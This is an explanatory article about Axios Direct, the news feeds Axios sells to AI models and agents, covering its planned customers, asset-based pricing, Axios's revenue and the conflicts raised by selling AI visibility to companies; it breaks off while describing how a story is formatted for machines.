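# Axios Direct, the news feeds Axios sells for AI models and agents

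## What did Axios announce in September 2026?

Axios Direct is a set of paid news feeds that deliver reporting from Axios, an American publisher, to customers' AI systems as it comes out. Jacquelyn Cameron, the chief revenue officer of Axios, described the product on 16 September 2026 at the Digiday Publishing Summit in Key Biscayne, Florida. *Axios preps new Axios Direct feeds for AI models, agents* (Peterson, 2026), published two days later by Digiday, the media and marketing trade publication that hosted the summit, reported that Axios would start selling the product that month. Axios would eventually offer three feeds, each for a different type of customer, starting with one for investment companies, which would pay an annual fee. Cameron also said that Axios had already met its revenue goal for 2026.

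### Axios and its business

Axios's founders came from Politico, a news outlet for people who follow American politics closely. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) article *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026) reports that Jim VandeHei and John Harris left the Washington Post in 2006 to found Politico with Mike Allen and the media owner Robert Allbritton, and that VandeHei, Allen and Roy Schwartz later left Politico to start Axios. *An early Axios investor talks about the future of VC-backed journalism* (Brewster, 2022) dates that departure to 2016. The publication launched in January 2017, according to The Rebooting Show, a podcast about the media business, so both years appear as the founding date. VandeHei is still the chief executive.

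The founders thought that online news had become too long and that publishers who chased clicks ended up putting out junk, a habit VandeHei named the "crap trap". So an Axios item usually has a few sentences and some bullet points, under recurring labels such as "Why it matters". Axios calls this style "smart brevity". Its 2022 report on its own sale had two sentences on the buyer and the price, one on the significance, and then bullets with the background.

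Much of this work reaches readers through free newsletters. Axios' *Sign up for free newsletters* lists, among others, morning and evening editions from Mike Allen and colleagues, daily newsletters on markets and the economy, and a weekday newsletter on the leaders of Congress. The traffic analyst Similarweb estimated that the Axios website had 32.9 million visits in March 2026, the most in a year, according to Press Gazette, which covers the news industry.

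Sponsors pay for the free part of Axios. Digiday has noted that Axios sells advertising directly to them and doesn't use the automated auctions that supply ads to most web pages. Many of these sponsors are companies that want lawmakers and regulators to hear them. Cameron told The Rebooting Show that she thinks of this business as "business to influence", and that having no opinion section helps because advertisers can appear in Axios without seeming to take a side. Axios also earns money from live events. Cameron said revenue from them grew 26 percent in 2025, but didn't give the amount.

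Axios also sells subscriptions to readers. According to the podcast's host, Brian Morrissey, VandeHei talked of subscriptions at $10,000 a year when Axios launched. Axios first introduced an expensive corporate subscription for communications professionals. AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, reported that Axios Pro, a paid line of specialist news, followed in February 2022. One of its products, Axios Pro Deals, covers mergers, acquisitions and investments, and Cameron expects the first buyers of Axios Direct to be Axios Pro Deals subscribers. An annual contract with an investment firm is much closer to VandeHei's original idea than a free newsletter is.

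Axios also covers local news. It bought the Charlotte Agenda, a North Carolina newsletter, in December 2020 and began to copy the model elsewhere, with one to four journalists in each newsroom. CJR reported that the company was due to be in 43 cities by the end of 2026, some of them with start-up money from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The local newsletters have more than two million subscribers but do not yet make a profit.

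Cox Enterprises, a family-owned company in Atlanta that also owns the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, invested in Axios in 2021 and has owned it since 2022. In its announcement of 8 August 2022, Cox Enterprises (2022) promised to take Axios into more cities, more national topics and "more premium niches for professionals". The founders stayed on to run the business. The usual figure for the price is a valuation of $525 million, which Axios (2022), reporting on its own sale, attributed to unnamed people familiar with the deal. Brewster, drawing on the New York Times, wrote that this was more than five times the revenue Axios expected for 2022, which would put that revenue below about $105 million. Cameron declined to give a revenue figure in September 2026, so this estimate is still one of the few public clues to the size of the business.

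### A terminal and an RSS feed for AI agents

Peterson compared Axios Direct to a Bloomberg terminal and an RSS feed, updated for AI agents.

A feed is a stream of items that a publisher sends, or lets software fetch, in a fixed format. A weather app, for example, can display a forecast because the forecaster supplies temperatures and times in an agreed order. RSS is an old, open feed format for websites. An RSS feed lists new items with a title, a link, a date and some text. Podcast apps still use RSS, finding new episodes by checking a show's feed for new entries. Publishers generally offer RSS feeds for free.

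Bloomberg, the financial data company, sells its terminal by subscription to traders, fund managers and others who need prices and news at once. A bond trader might see a headline about a central bank's decision on the terminal, watch prices move on the same screen, message a colleague and place an order, all within a minute or two. Cameron stressed that Axios Direct needs no dedicated machine. The terminal began as one but now runs as software on ordinary computers, so this difference is smaller than it sounds.

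A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions and carries out language tasks. Anyone who asks ChatGPT to shorten a letter is using one. News can get into an LLM's answers by two routes, and the difference matters a good deal to publishers.

One route is training, in which a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers using a large body of text. The model retains a lot from that text, but training doesn't give it news published afterward. The other route is retrieval, in which software fetches a text at the time of the question and gives it to the model to answer from, so the answer can draw on today's news. A publisher can stop supplying new articles for retrieval when a contract ends, but it has much less hope of getting an article removed from a trained model.

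An AI agent is an LLM that has tools and takes several steps for a user, such as searching, reading and acting. *Axios and Every test publishing for AI agents* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites an example from WIRED. Michelle Seo, a public relations consultant in San Diego, gets a briefing every morning from an agent called Chattiana. The briefing combines her agenda with topics from the newsletters she follows and links to the sources.

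The Audiencers' *Are machines our most valuable audience?* argues that agents work through LLMs, which do best with simple text and gain nothing from buttons, menus and page layouts. This is slightly simplified, because some agents can now work from screenshots, but plain text is usually easier and cheaper to process. In a Reuters Institute report on trends for 2026, which CJR cited, more than 75 percent of news executives expected apps built on agents to have a "large" or "very large" impact on publishers.

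Peterson compared Axios Direct to RSS and the terminal. Like RSS, it sends out new items in a standard form that a program can pick up without a person visiting the site. Like the terminal, it sells fast news at a yearly rate to professionals who can make money from it. The new part is that an AI agent can receive the items, whereas podcast apps and terminals present them to a person. An agent could take a report of a takeover, check it against the list of companies a fund has invested in, and alert the fund's manager, or take further action if the fund had allowed it to.

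Abu-Fadel writes that the feeds put structured information ahead of the traditional article, and that Axios is cutting back some of the narrative for machine use. Structured data is information split into labelled fields. A takeover, for example, might have separate fields for the buyer, seller, price and date, which a newspaper story would spread over several paragraphs. Axios has to change less than most publishers because much of its output already consists of short passages under standard labels.

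The comparison is only partly accurate. A terminal comes with market prices, analysis and a messaging system, while Cameron and VandeHei have described only feeds of Axios's own news and information. RSS also lets any programmer subscribe to any site, but Axios leaves out that openness because it wants to be paid.

According to Abu-Fadel, Axios's chief operating officer, Allison Murphy, sees AI as a tool that helps the company reach people, not as a new audience. This seems right for someone like Seo, who reads her briefing and follows the links. It is harder to apply to an investment firm whose agent might act on a report before anyone there has read it.

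### From the spring memo to December

Axios had been moving in this direction for some months. In a memo to staff on 20 March 2026, which Axios (2026) published in April, VandeHei wrote that LLMs were replacing Google search but were not yet sending meaningful traffic to media sites. He said the company had signed a content deal with OpenAI and was in talks with others. He expected LLMs to be a vital part of media economics, and the "architecture and exclusivity" of Axios content to be highly valuable. He named no product, and admitted that nobody knew how a world built around LLMs would work.

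Six months later, the idea had a name and a sales plan. VandeHei made the next public statement after Cameron's appearance in Florida, in *Axios ahead* on 24 October 2026 (VandeHei, 2026). He set out how he thought serious journalism could survive AI and listed four bets that Axios was making. Axios Direct is part of the third, moving beyond the open web. The others are an AI system to support local reporters, newsletters for particular job titles, and more in-person events. He called Axios Direct "a new business line" that sells clean, real-time feeds of vetted news to "businesses and others".

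The passage gives no price, customer or launch date. VandeHei writes, in the present tense, that companies are building their own LLMs and pay to take in good reporting, but he may mean the market in general. Abu-Fadel reported four days later that the feed for companies that train internal models would not arrive until the following year, so VandeHei's sentence is weak evidence that anyone was already paying Axios for it.

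The same account is the main source for the claim that Axios Direct is on sale. According to Abu-Fadel, the first feed "launched this fall" for Axios Pro Deals subscribers and gives their agents access to reporting on mergers and acquisitions. This claim calls for some caution because the article mostly retells the WIRED story and appeared on The Media Copilot, a site about AI and journalism that drafts such posts with AI and has human editors revise them. Several of the article's details do match Peterson's September report, including the summit, the likeness to a Bloomberg terminal and the link with Axios Pro Deals. Peterson had also written before the event that the product would go to market in September, and VandeHei wrote in October that Axios had "created" the business line. These statements are consistent with an autumn launch but don't confirm it.

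Nearly everything known about the product comes from Cameron, VandeHei and Murphy, three executives with a reason to present it well. That is normal for something so new. Only Axios can say what it plans to sell and to whom, but it is a less reliable source on demand. Cameron's remark that suitable clients already subscribe to Axios Pro Deals shows where the sales team will start, but not how many of those clients have agreed to buy. News coverage in November and early December 2026 appears to have added no customer names or sales figures.

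## Who are the three feeds for, and what would they pay?

Axios plans one feed for investment firms, one for companies that train language models for their own use, and one for individual subscribers who have an AI agent. Peterson quotes Cameron calling these "three pathways" to revenue that Axios doesn't have yet. Cameron has explained how Axios will set the price for investment firms but hasn't given an amount. The other two feeds have no public price.

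### Investment firms

Cameron described the first customers as clients "who will take an action off of that information", by which she meant investment companies with high assets under management (the total value of the investments a firm manages for its clients).

Axios already sells to dealmakers and investors. In The Rebooting Show's *How Axios segments its audience*, an interview from about a year before the Florida summit, Cameron named them as one of five groups that Axios organizes its business around, along with influencers, senior executives, communications professionals and what she called smart local professionals. The main product for dealmakers is Axios Pro Deals, and on its sales page Axios lists KKR, Warburg Pincus, Lightspeed and Insight Partners among the organizations that have it.

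Abu-Fadel mentions only merger and acquisition reporting in the feed, but Pro Deals subscribers also get a Deals Tracker, with data on more than 60,000 deals that they can filter and download. Axios hasn't said whether the feed includes the tracker. The tracker would suit an agent well because its data is already structured, and an agent could use it to compare a new deal with earlier ones.

A firm would use this feed for retrieval. If Axios reported that a rival had opened talks with a company the firm was thinking of buying, the agent could show the partner in charge the story and the firm's own notes on the company.

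This feed is probably on sale already. Peterson reports that the annual fee will vary with a company's size and its assets under management. Cameron called the feed "an important upsell" for Pro Deals clients, who already buy from Axios.

### What Pro Deals costs

The price of Pro Deals is the closest thing to a public price for Axios Direct, but it is less reliable than it looks. Abu-Fadel gives $2,499 a year for an all-access subscription, a figure that dates from the launch of Axios Pro. In January 2022, Turvill and Kersley (2022), in *Axios launches $599-a-year Pro newsletters*, reported that one newsletter cost $599 a year and the full set $1,799, rising to $2,499 when the opening offer ended. InPublishing's *Axios launches subscription product Axios Pro* noted that subscribers had to pay for the whole year because there was no monthly option. A year later, Digiday's *Axios Pro generated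 $2 million in 2022* still gave the prices as $599 and $2,499.

Either Axios has held the price for more than four years or Abu-Fadel repeated an old one. Axios lists no price on its sales page and asks firms to talk to the sales team. It also offers organizations a reduced rate, according to its help pages. The package has probably shrunk, since Status, a newsletter about the media business, reported that Axios had moved the work of its Pro policy reporters into free newsletters.

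Few subscribers seem to have paid the full $2,499. The 2022 revenue of about $2 million came from more than 3,000 subscribers, so the average was at most about $670, not much more than the price of one newsletter. The $2,499 is best read as a list price for one person. It is very weak evidence of what a large investment firm pays for Pro Deals, and even weaker evidence of what it would pay for a feed.

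VandeHei has sold expensive news to companies before. Politico Pro, which started in 2011 while he was at Politico, charged $3,295 for an individual subscription, but Digiday reported that most of its revenue came from corporate subscriptions at more than $8,000. The investment feed moves even further from individual pricing, since its fee depends on the firm and apparently not on how many of its people read the news.

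### Why charge by assets under management?

The same news is worth more to a firm with more money to invest. If the feed raised a fund's annual return by one thousandth of a percentage point, it would be worth $5,000 a year to a fund with $500 million and $500,000 to a fund with $50 billion. Axios spends the same on the reporting either way, and sending a second copy costs it almost nothing. If Axios charged everyone the same price, it would either lose the small fund or collect far less than the large one would be willing to pay.

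Investment managers commonly charge clients a percentage of assets, so the amount a firm manages is a fair guide to what it can afford. That amount is also easy to check, because larger investment advisers in the United States have to report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The usual alternatives are to charge per reader (a "seat") or per request (a "query"). The table compares them for two invented funds. The prices are also invented, but the seat price is close to the reported price of Pro Deals.

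| How the publisher charges | Small fund: $500 million, 5 analysts | Large fund: $50 billion, 50 analysts |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 per seat, every analyst subscribes | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| $2,500 per seat, one agent reads for everyone | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 10 cents per query | $5,000 (50,000 queries) | $10,000 (100,000 queries) |
| $5,000 plus $2 per $1 million of assets | $6,000 | $105,000 |

If an agent reads the news for the large fund's fifty analysts, the fund needs one seat instead of fifty, and the publisher loses 98 percent of its seat revenue from them even though they all still get the news. The publisher's contract could forbid the agent to pass anything on, but then the fund would have little use for the agent, and the publisher would struggle to detect a breach.

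Charging per query creates a different problem by making the bill depend on how the customer sets up its software. The large fund in the table fetches each item once and serves all its analysts from a stored copy, so it pays only twice as much as the small fund, which has a hundredth of the assets. If the small fund's agent checked for news once a minute, day and night, it would make 525,600 queries a year and cost the fund $52,560. Paying per query also gives a fund a reason to check less often, which defeats the purpose of a fast feed.

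The asset-based fee avoids both problems because it stays the same whether one agent or fifty people read the items, and both sides know the amount in advance. But at these prices the small fund would pay $6,000 for news worth $5,000 to it, so it would do better not to buy. The large fund would pay $105,000 for news worth $500,000. This may be why Cameron spoke of firms with *high* assets under management.

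In the same example, selling the feed could also reduce Axios's revenue. If the large fund keeps its fifty seats and adds the feed, it pays $230,000 in all. But if the agent works well, the fund may decide that one seat is enough and pay $107,500, less than it paid before the feed existed. To prevent that loss, Axios would have to set the fee high enough to cover the seats it might lose, or sell the seats and the feed as one package.

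Assets are only a rough guide to how much a firm can do with news. An index fund, which holds the shares in a published list, may hardly ever react to a headline, while a much smaller hedge fund may react to headlines all day. The sales page also lists Pro Deals clients that aren't mainly investment managers, including Johnson & Johnson, which makes medicines and medical devices, and Evercore, which earns most of its money by advising on deals. The fee also depends on company size, which could be there for clients like these, but Cameron hasn't explained how size and assets are combined.

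Other sellers of information still charge by the number of users when people do the reading. LexisNexis' *Flexible pricing to fit your research needs* lists prices for its news and company research service that depend on subscription length and number of users, including for the version with AI features. LexisNexis negotiates a price with each customer for its custom packages, which can be delivered through an API (a connection that lets one program request data from another). Axios seems to be moving toward similar negotiations, with assets as the starting point.

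### Companies with their own models

In 2027, Axios plans to start the feed for internal models, which companies run for their own staff. A consulting firm, for example, might want an assistant that knows its past projects and keeps up with the industries the firm advises. The buyers could be almost any kind of business, and none of Cameron's five groups describes them well. The person signing the contract might run a data department and not read Axios newsletters. An investment firm that builds its own model might be a candidate for both this feed and the one for investors.

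It isn't clear what the companies would do with the reporting. Abu-Fadel talks about training, while VandeHei writes about companies that "ingest" reporting, which could cover training or retrieval.

A live feed suits retrieval much better than training. Companies train or retrain a model from time to time, and for that they would want a large archive delivered at once. They may therefore end up using the "training" feed mostly for retrieval.

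Whether a company uses the articles for retrieval or training affects the price. Retrieval suits an annual fee because the company has to keep paying to get new articles. A company that has trained a model on five years of Axios reporting keeps most of the benefit after it stops paying, so Axios would want more money at the start or a contract that limits how long the company may use the model.

Axios couldn't use assets under management to price a feed for a hospital chain or a carmaker, but it could charge by revenue or number of employees, or negotiate. VandeHei seems comfortable negotiating. Describing the OpenAI deal, he told CJR that if the payment feels fair, "you say yes".

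He also wrote in October that Axios is helping organizations restructure their own content so that AI systems make fewer mistakes about them. He didn't present this service as part of Axios Direct, but the same companies might well want both.

### Subscribers with personal agents

The feed for individuals would send Axios reporting to subscribers' agents. Abu-Fadel gives no date or price for it and doesn't say which parts of Axios it would carry. Subscribers would use it for personal briefings like the one Chattiana prepares for Michelle Seo every morning, so it would also rely on retrieval.

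It is harder to see why anyone would pay for this feed. Anyone with a free account can read Axios's general and local news, and only the Pro material requires a paid subscription. Seo's agent already uses newsletters instead. To be worth paying for, a feed would have to include Pro reporting or be much more convenient or detailed than an email.

The idea fits better with the future VandeHei expects, in which AI and new devices will fully personalize what people read by 2030, down to news of their competitors and their child's school district. His planned newsletters for particular job titles follow the same thinking. People often tell an AI system what they do for a living, so an agent working for a chief financial officer could request Axios material written for that job.

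For now, the closest comparison is Every, a publication about AI that charges $288 a year. Its founder, Dan Shipper, sees that fee as covering both subscribers and their agents. A recent 8,000-word Every article on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, came with a database of the reporting behind it, which a subscriber's agent can turn into a summary, a podcast or a video. If readers get used to terms like these, Axios will struggle to charge them again for their agents.

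Each customer would also bring in little income. At Every's price, Axios would need about 365 subscribers to match the $105,000 from the large fund in the invented example, which helps explain why investment firms come first. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, a professor of communication at the University of Copenhagen, described the market as "emerging" and "extremely uneven", and said publishers still have to work out how to price access for agents.

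### Is AI the audience?

Allison Murphy, the chief operating officer, thinks the concise Axios format works well for retrieval because "time is money for crawlers", the programs that fetch web pages automatically. But she still calls AI "a tool that helps us reach our audience". Other Axios executives also put people first. In the staff memo that Axios published in April, VandeHei wrote of making its content indispensable "to readers and therefore to LLMs". *LLM citation mastery* (Brooker, 2026) passes on advice from Nicholas Johnston, the publisher of Axios, on how to get LLMs to cite a news site, and a citation is useful to a publisher mostly because a person may see it and follow it.

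Murphy's description fits the feed for individual subscribers best, because a person at the other end wants to know the news. Even so, Axios would lose some of its contact with that person. Daudens (2026), in *Your journalism. Someone else's AI. Now what?*, quotes Nathalie Malinarich of the BBC, who expects its journalism to reach people "who probably might not know it's from us". Someone who pays for an Axios feed knows that Axios is one of the sources, but perhaps not which sentences came from it. Axios might not know much about the reader either. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI agents are coming for news* points out that publishers can't see who reads their work through AI tools, or how. This matters because Axios's sponsors pay to reach particular people, and an agent that summarizes a newsletter has no reason to include the advertisement.

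Murphy's description holds for an investment firm if its agent alerts a fund manager, who then reads the report and decides. If the agent can place a trade by itself, the manager may see only the result. Cameron's phrase about clients who "take an action" covers both cases.

Murphy's view is least convincing for companies that train their own models. After a model has trained on thousands of Axios articles, they may influence its answer to a question unrelated to the news, without the answer ever mentioning Axios. The employee who asked reads the model's answer but is hardly part of Axios's audience. Murphy's description does fit if the company uses retrieval and its assistant links to the articles, because the employee can still find the original report.

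In all three cases a person or a company pays, so Murphy is right that the machine is not the customer. But Axios will have to write at least some of its output for software to process first. The prices make more sense if it does, because a fee based on assets doesn't depend on anyone reading the output.

### What Axios has not published

As of early December 2026, a firm thinking of buying Axios Direct would have to ask the sales team about most of the terms. Besides the prices, Axios has not made public:

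- The format. Axios has published no list of fields and no sample, and hasn't said whether each item includes the full article.
- The delivery speed. VandeHei calls the feeds "real-time", which could mean a second or several minutes. Axios also hasn't said whether feed customers get a story before Pro Deals subscribers do.
- The permitted uses. A buyer would need to know whether it may store the items, train a model on them, show them to its own clients, or keep them after the contract ends.
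- The customers. KKR and the other organizations on the sales page are there as users of Pro Deals, and Axios hasn't named any of them as a buyer of Axios Direct.
- Liability for errors. Axios hasn't said how it would send out a correction, or who would bear the loss if a fund's agent acted on a report that turned out to be wrong.

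## Why does Axios want new income when its revenue is growing?

### What Cameron said about revenue

At the Florida summit, Cameron said that Axios had reached its 2026 revenue goal in September. She wouldn't give the goal or the total. Peterson reports that she put growth over 2025 at "somewhere between 10% and 50%".

That range is too wide to be very informative. If revenue in 2025 was 100, revenue in 2026 could be anywhere from 110 to 150. A company takes about seven years to double in size at 10 percent annual growth, but less than two at 50 percent.

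By 16 September, about 71 percent of the year had passed. If Axios had already earned its full-year goal by then and kept earning at the same rate, it would finish the year about 41 percent above the goal. With growth of 20 percent, the goal would have been about 15 percent below the previous year's revenue, which means Axios would have planned to shrink. It seems more likely that Cameron was counting contracts already signed for the rest of the year, since sponsors book campaigns ahead and many subscribers pay annually.

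*Axios' Future* (Korach, 2025) describes a November 2025 memo in which VandeHei told staff that Axios had already passed its revenue goal for the year. In May 2026, Adweek's *Axios Bets That AI Can Make Local News Pay* (2026) reported that Axios had hit its first-half goals early. This is decent evidence that business is going better than management planned, but Axios chooses the targets and hasn't published them.

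The growth must have come almost entirely from what Axios already sold, because the first Axios Direct feed was only coming to market in the month when Axios reached the goal. Peterson describes the feeds as a way to keep up that pace of growth in 2027 and beyond.

### How much would the feeds have to earn?

The last published total for Axios's revenue is a forecast for 2022, made public at the time of the sale to Cox. Poynter, quoting the New York Times, put it at more than $100 million. According to the same account, Axios had been profitable in each of the previous three years but didn't expect a profit in 2022, partly because it was investing in Axios HQ, its software for workplace communications. Axios reported at the time that the sale would make Axios HQ a separate company, so the forecast may include income that the news business no longer has.

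Figures for parts of the business are also old. AdExchanger reported that Axios had earned more by the third quarter of 2022 than in all of 2021, and that it eventually wanted an even split between advertising and subscriptions. It was still far from an even split. Axios Pro brought in $2 million in 2022, about 2 percent of the projected total, although Axios had other subscriptions too. In the third quarter of 2023, Axios passed its goal of $10 million from event sponsorship for the year, according to Digiday (2023).

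Suppose Axios wants Axios Direct to add 5 percent to its revenue. The table shows how many clients it would need at three invented fees. The lowest and highest fees are those for the small and large funds in the earlier pricing example. Axios's current revenue is unknown, so the table uses two round numbers for it.

| Annual fee per client | If Axios earns $100 million (5% is $5 million) | If Axios earns $200 million (5% is $10 million) |
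|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 834 clients | 1,667 clients |
| $25,000 | 200 clients | 400 clients |
| $105,000 | 48 clients | 96 clients |

Signing 48 large investment firms seems achievable for Axios, which already has KKR and Warburg Pincus as subscribers, but signing more than 800 small ones would take much more sales work. Even the smaller target of $5 million is two and a half times what Axios Pro earned in its first year. Axios would also need extra clients to make up for any seats that firms cancel.

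If Axios earned $100 million in 2025, Cameron's range means it added between $10 million and $50 million in 2026 without the feeds. Another $5 million from the feeds would be welcome, especially if clients renewed every year, but it wouldn't transform the business.

### Job cuts and local news

Higher revenue doesn't guarantee higher profit. Axios hasn't published its costs or profit for these years, but it has cut jobs several times while its revenue was growing.

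Axios made the first layoffs in its history in 2024. The Daily Beast's *Axios CEO Cuts 10 Percent of Staff in Most 'Difficult' Moment* reported that the company dismissed 50 of roughly 500 employees, and that VandeHei wanted to "get ahead of the tectonic shifts" in media, technology and readers' habits. In November 2025, the same month as the memo about beating the revenue goal, Axios cut 19 jobs in product, technology and design, according to Korach.

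Axios laid off another eleven people in March 2026, this time in the newsroom. They worked on the news desk and in the visual and social media departments, CJR reports. Nicholas Johnston, the publisher, told staff that Axios was beginning to see "how AI can help us automate some tasks", according to TheWrap. Days later, in the memo that Axios (2026) published, VandeHei wrote that revenue, traffic and demand for events were all rising. He also wrote that the product, design and technology team was doing twice the work with half the people it had two years earlier, and that Axios would spend more on reporters with expertise in their subjects.

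Axios may therefore be moving money from jobs it thinks software can do to reporting that software can't. The cuts could also mean that its profits are thin. The public figures fit both explanations, and either one would give Axios a reason to sell the same reporting a second time.

Axios spends some of its money on local news. Its established local markets are profitable, but the local operation as a whole isn't, according to Flashes and Flames' *How Axios aims to crack local news* (2026). Advertising is the operation's largest source of income, and the number of readers who pay to support it rose from 7,000 at the end of 2025 to 15,000 in May 2026. Axios is also trying a cheaper approach in new places, where one reporter covers two communities and writes two newsletters a week for each. OpenAI provides start-up money, but under a deal that lasts only three years.

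Axios has more than 100 local reporters, and CJR found that it was advertising local jobs in August 2026 at $65,000 to $125,000 a year. A hundred salaries in that range would cost roughly $6.5 million to $12.5 million, before benefits, editors or sales staff. An extra $5 million from Axios Direct would pay for about two fifths to three quarters of that.

An Axios spokesperson told CJR that the company had expected local news to be unprofitable at this stage. VandeHei said it would be "a great success" if each city turned a profit within five years. In the meantime, Axios has to pay for the expansion.

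### Is search traffic really collapsing?

VandeHei gives a different reason for Axios Direct: "Search is dying and bots are polluting the web." For two decades, publishers let Google list their pages because Google sent them readers, who could be shown advertisements or persuaded to subscribe. Google now often writes an answer above the links, and many people read no further.

*Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links* (VandeHei, 2026) describes a "total collapse" in traffic from Google Search and includes Axios among the sites affected, but the figures it gives are less extreme. Chartbeat, which measures audiences for publishers, found that Google Search traffic to publishers had fallen 34 percent in a year. Over two years, visits from search engines fell 60 percent for small publishers, 47 percent for medium ones and 22 percent for large ones.

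Total US visits to top news sites fell 30 percent, from a peak of about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, according to Similarweb figures published in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) puts the number of sites at roughly 100.

The chart doesn't give the period each number covers, but 47.6 million can't be a monthly total for all the sites combined, because CNN alone had 48.4 million visits from search in July 2026 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic*). The numbers are probably daily averages, though they could be monthly averages per site. The fall is the same size either way.

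The starting point matters more, because news sites were unusually busy around the US presidential election in November 2024, and some of the fall since then would have happened without AI. Abu-Fadel instead compares July 2026 with July 2024 and finds a drop of 32 percent for the ten largest US news sites and 37 percent for the top 50. But July 2024 was also a busy month for news, with an attempt on Donald Trump's life and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race.

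Visits from search to those 50 sites fell 42 percent, more than visits overall, which suggests that search has changed. A Pew Research Center study suggests the same. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of Google visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15 percent when none did. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1 percent of those with a summary. As Abu-Fadel notes, Pew was comparing different searches, so the summaries may not account for the whole difference. People may, for instance, get summaries more often for questions that a short answer settles.

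AI products send very little traffic in return, an average of 0.4 percent of visits to the top 50 sites. A site that had 1,000 visits in July 2024 and lost the average share of its traffic would have had 630 two years later, including two or three from AI products.

The decline continued into the autumn, though not for every site. Press Gazette's *Top 50 US news websites* (2026) found that 90 percent of the largest US news sites lost traffic in September. *NYT traffic gains 11%* (Rijo, 2026) reported that ten of the 50 biggest English-language news sites grew in October. Visits to the New York Times rose 11 percent, while the Indian sites News18 and Hindustan Times lost about half of their visits or more.

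Axios may be another exception. VandeHei's March memo said traffic was rising, and Similarweb's estimate for that month was the highest in a year. This is consistent with what he wrote in July about Google, because newsletters and direct visits can make up for lost search traffic. But it makes falling search traffic a poor explanation for Axios's finances so far. Sponsors who want to reach lawmakers care more about who reads a newsletter than about how many people arrive from Google.

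The decline of search makes more sense as a reason to prepare for later years. In a memo obtained by Tani (2025, *Axios CEO*), VandeHei told staff that they were entering a "post-news era" in which value lay in information. If a publisher loses readers because people come to rely on agents, it can earn something by selling to those agents. But the first feed won't replace the readers Axios loses from search. Its buyers are investment firms, most of which probably didn't need Google to find Axios. A fast, useful feed would be worth buying for those firms even if search traffic recovered completely.

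### Helping companies appear in AI answers

Axios also plans to make money from AI by helping companies appear in the answers that AI systems give, a practice known as generative engine optimization (GEO). The older equivalent, search engine optimization (SEO), is meant to move a page up Google's results. Johnston told Brooker that SEO is "not the answer anymore".

A carmaker, for example, might want ChatGPT to mention its new model when someone asks for a safe family car. It could rewrite its website so that the safety rating comes first, in plain text, or try to get more independent sites to write about the car.

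At the Cannes Lions advertising festival in June 2026, Cameron explained why Axios thinks it can help. She said AI systems often scrape only the top 30 percent of a page before moving on, according to *Time and Axios turn AI prominence into advertising revenue* (Ponsford, 2026). An Axios item states the news and why it matters in that part of the page. By July, VandeHei was writing that Axios was among the publishers that leading LLMs cite most and was working with companies to see if they could get similar results. Axios hasn't disclosed the price, clients or income of this business, so its size is even harder to estimate than that of Axios Direct.

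Companies do seem interested. Muck Rack, which sells software to public relations teams, surveyed 1,115 communications professionals in May and June 2026. Axios' *Nobody owns GEO* (2026) reports that 73 percent called GEO at least somewhat important to their strategy, but 29 percent said nobody at their organization was responsible for it. Axios already sells subscriptions to communications professionals, so it knows how to reach these customers.

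Muck Rack also studied which sources AI systems cite. It found that 84 percent of citations went to "earned media", roughly meaning coverage that a company gets without paying for it, and that journalism made up 27 percent of cited sources. At the Cannes event, Isabel Perry of the marketing company Dept presented the 84 percent figure as the share of AI citations that are publishers. The journalism figure is a better guide to what a news publisher can offer.

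Other publishers sell similar services. Future, which owns Tom's Guide and Marie Claire, told Digiday that AI citations of its sites for a Samsung campaign rose 28 percent in three months. That figure comes from the seller and doesn't show whether the citations led anyone to buy a phone. Stacker, a startup that places companies' sponsored articles with publishers, said its annual recurring revenue grew from about $1 million in January 2024 to nearly $10 million in March 2026. But Digiday's *Media Briefing* notes that some advertising agencies struggled to make lasting income from tools that track AI visibility because clients saw limited results. It says such services are unlikely to make up for the search traffic that publishers have lost.

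### Can Axios sell both news and visibility?

The obvious objection is that Axios would be selling trusted news to one group of customers and a place in AI answers to another. Axios' *GEO drives new brand-media deals* (2026) explains why the two might conflict: AI systems favor what third parties write about a company over what the company pays to publish. If companies can pay those third parties for influence over AI answers, a citation is weaker evidence that someone independent checked the facts.

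How serious this is depends on the service. Teaching a hospital to put its opening hours at the top of a page does no obvious harm, and may stop a chatbot from giving patients the wrong hours. VandeHei describes Axios's content-restructuring service in similar terms, saying it will "reduce misinformation" about organizations' work and products. This is the closest Axios has come to a reply.

Time has gone further. Mark Howard, its chief operating officer, told the Cannes event that AI companies' bots see a stripped-down version of the Time website, and that Time sends content made for advertisers to those pages. He described a planned product that would never appear on the public web as "marketing to the bots". Someone who gets an advertiser's claim from a chatbot may see only that it came from Time, without the "sponsored" label that a magazine reader can see above an article. Nothing Axios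 has said publicly shows that it sends advertisers' content to bots in this way, but Cameron's talk of "popping" in LLMs could cover more than tidying up clients' websites.

The conflict would matter most to the buyers of Axios Direct. Suppose a drug company pays Axios for advice on AI visibility while Axios reports on a possible takeover of that company. A fund whose agent reads the report would want to know about the payment, and would want a promise that sponsored material stays out of the feed. VandeHei's phrase "vetted news and information" suggests that sponsored material will be kept out, but Axios hasn't published a rule on this.

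When CJR asked VandeHei about conflicts of interest in the OpenAI deal, he said readers would judge whether the coverage was biased: "The market will set the relationship." He also said both sides took Axios's editorial independence for granted. CJR found that Axios had continued to cover damaging allegations against OpenAI, which counts in Axios's favor. Publishers have also long sold advertisements to companies they report on.

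But readers can judge a conflict only if they know about it. CJR reports that Axios doesn't mention the OpenAI deal in most of its coverage of OpenAI. An agent that receives a few labelled fields would have even less information, unless one of those fields listed the company's payments to Axios.

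## How does a news feed for AI systems work, and does it improve their answers?

Axios hasn't published the format of Axios Direct or explained how customers' software connects to it. But other publishers and software companies have described how they supply text to AI systems, and Axios will probably use some mix of their methods.

### One story in three forms

Suppose Axios reports at 9:02 one morning that Harrow Foods is in talks to buy Pellwick, a snack maker, for $2.4 billion. (Both companies are invented.) The story is 240 words long and relies on two people familiar with the talks.

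On a website, those 240 words sit inside HTML, the code a browser uses to build a page. The same file holds the menus, the newsletter sign-up box, links to other stories, and scripts that load ads and count visits. A program that fetches the page gets all of this code, most of which a reader never sees.

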